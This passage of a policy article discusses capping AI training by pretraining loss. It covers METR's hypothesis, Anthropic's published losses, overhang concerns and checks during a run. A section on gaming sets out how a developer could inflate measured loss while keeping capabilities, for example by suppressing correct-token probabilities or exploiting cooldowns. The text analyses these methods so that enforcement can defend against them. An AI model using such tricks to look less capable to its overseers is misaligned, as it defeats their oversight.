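Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a 5 December research note described by Techkoll. A finished model's score depends on its base model's loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Loss does not measure how well a model uses those tokens, and Pachocki states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower loss. Models can write as much as they need on the two indices, so their scores reflect both factors.

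At OpenAI, pretraining loss hardly moved up to late 2025, while reasoning models learned to make much better use of long answers. In 2026 the loss fell quickly. An index that depends on both pretraining and reasoning could rise at a steady rate throughout if gains from longer reasoning slowed as pretraining improved faster. The METR note presents this only as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, models made to answer immediately, without any reasoning, should show a break in their scores in early 2026.

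The timing of earlier breaks supports the idea. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores had a similar break in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL was the cause both times. OpenAI's break in capabilities therefore came more than a year before its break in loss.

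Someone who had fitted a curve from loss to final capability in 2023, and who knew GPT-5.2's loss in advance, would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would be about as capable as GPT-4. It was far more capable, almost entirely because of post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov estimates that, at fixed perplexity, open-weight models improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

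### Anthropic's response

*Don't Worry About the Vase* called on Anthropic to publish its losses too, and Kaplan did so on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. It may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This roughly fits gw's explanation, since a company that never stalled has no backlog to apply, but that explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic sped up at all. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves can't show which has the better base model.

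Kaplan values loss as a forecast of the base model, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it that a complete system for pacing AI development would need to address. Comparing loss with ECI, he notes that large-scale RL greatly raised the capabilities of Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss, so he thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable.

### Gaming and unused progress

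Published losses are informative today because companies have every reason to make them as low as possible. If there were a limit on how low loss could go, a company close to it would instead benefit from a model whose measured loss was higher than its abilities would suggest.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a capable model with a high loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that, but subtler changes can also raise the loss. If, for one token in every 200, the probability of the correct token is divided by 22,000, the loss on each of those tokens rises by 10 nats and the average loss rises by 0.05 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then measure 0.75, a difference of about four months at OpenAI's 2026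 pace.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to recover abilities the company had hidden. Changes that a company might make for good reasons would be harder to judge. For example, a developer with no intent to deceive may worsen a model's ordinary next-token loss by training it to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, or by using an unusual tokenizer or data mix.

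Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that it is trivial to deliberately sabotage performance on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

A limit on loss also leaves companies free to keep inventing better training methods without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If someone stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could catch up very quickly. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers to cap companies' computing power, because that also slows the research. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes the opposite point in Don't Worry About the Vase, arguing that much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which loss reflects but a measure of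 compute alone does not.

Post-training is the other big gap. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

They support the proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. A temporary delay still gives safety work more time, and an overhang makes things worse overall only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of that time. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the rules. They argue that the proposal's incompleteness is a reason to add further limits rather than to reject it, unless a weak agreement takes the place of a stronger one. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

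### Applying a loss limit during a run

A loss limit is easier for a developer to check during a run than a limit based on dangerous abilities. Measuring loss requires only a checkpoint and some held-out text, without any tasks for the model to solve, and loss changes smoothly. The final loss is also the most accurate part of the forecast. At a loss of 0.70, a percentage error as small as Marin's on its largest Delphi model would be 0.0014 nats. Most forecasts are less accurate than that, but a well-run company should usually know long before a run ends whether it is heading for 0.76 or 0.70.

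The rule would have to specify whether to measure loss before or after a cooldown, which lowered it by 0.065 nats in the earlier example from Tissue and colleagues' law. The drop might be smaller on OpenAI's code, where the loss is lower. But if it were that large, a developer could stop a run at a measured loss of 0.76, comply with a limit of 0.70, and still have weights that a short cooldown would take below 0.70. The fair test is to cool down a branch of the run and measure its loss. The rule would also have to account for a late switch to more code or math data, which can lower the loss on a code-based test set long after the developer made the forecast.

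Someone also has to decide which loss is dangerous, because loss forecasts don't show that. OpenAI's table matched abilities to losses only after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki doesn't claim to know this for the next window either.

Larsen and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the limit at the current frontier. They already think companies should slow down, so they don't need to know what a model at 0.70 could do. But a company that later wanted to resume training would have to decide how much lower the next model's loss may go, with no scores from any model at that level. Even a small decrease could cross the threshold for an ability nobody has tested for, and a model that stays above the limit could still acquire a dangerous ability in post-training.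 A company that used such a limit would therefore still have to test its cooled-down checkpoints after fine-tuning and RL, and include tasks that none of its earlier models could do.
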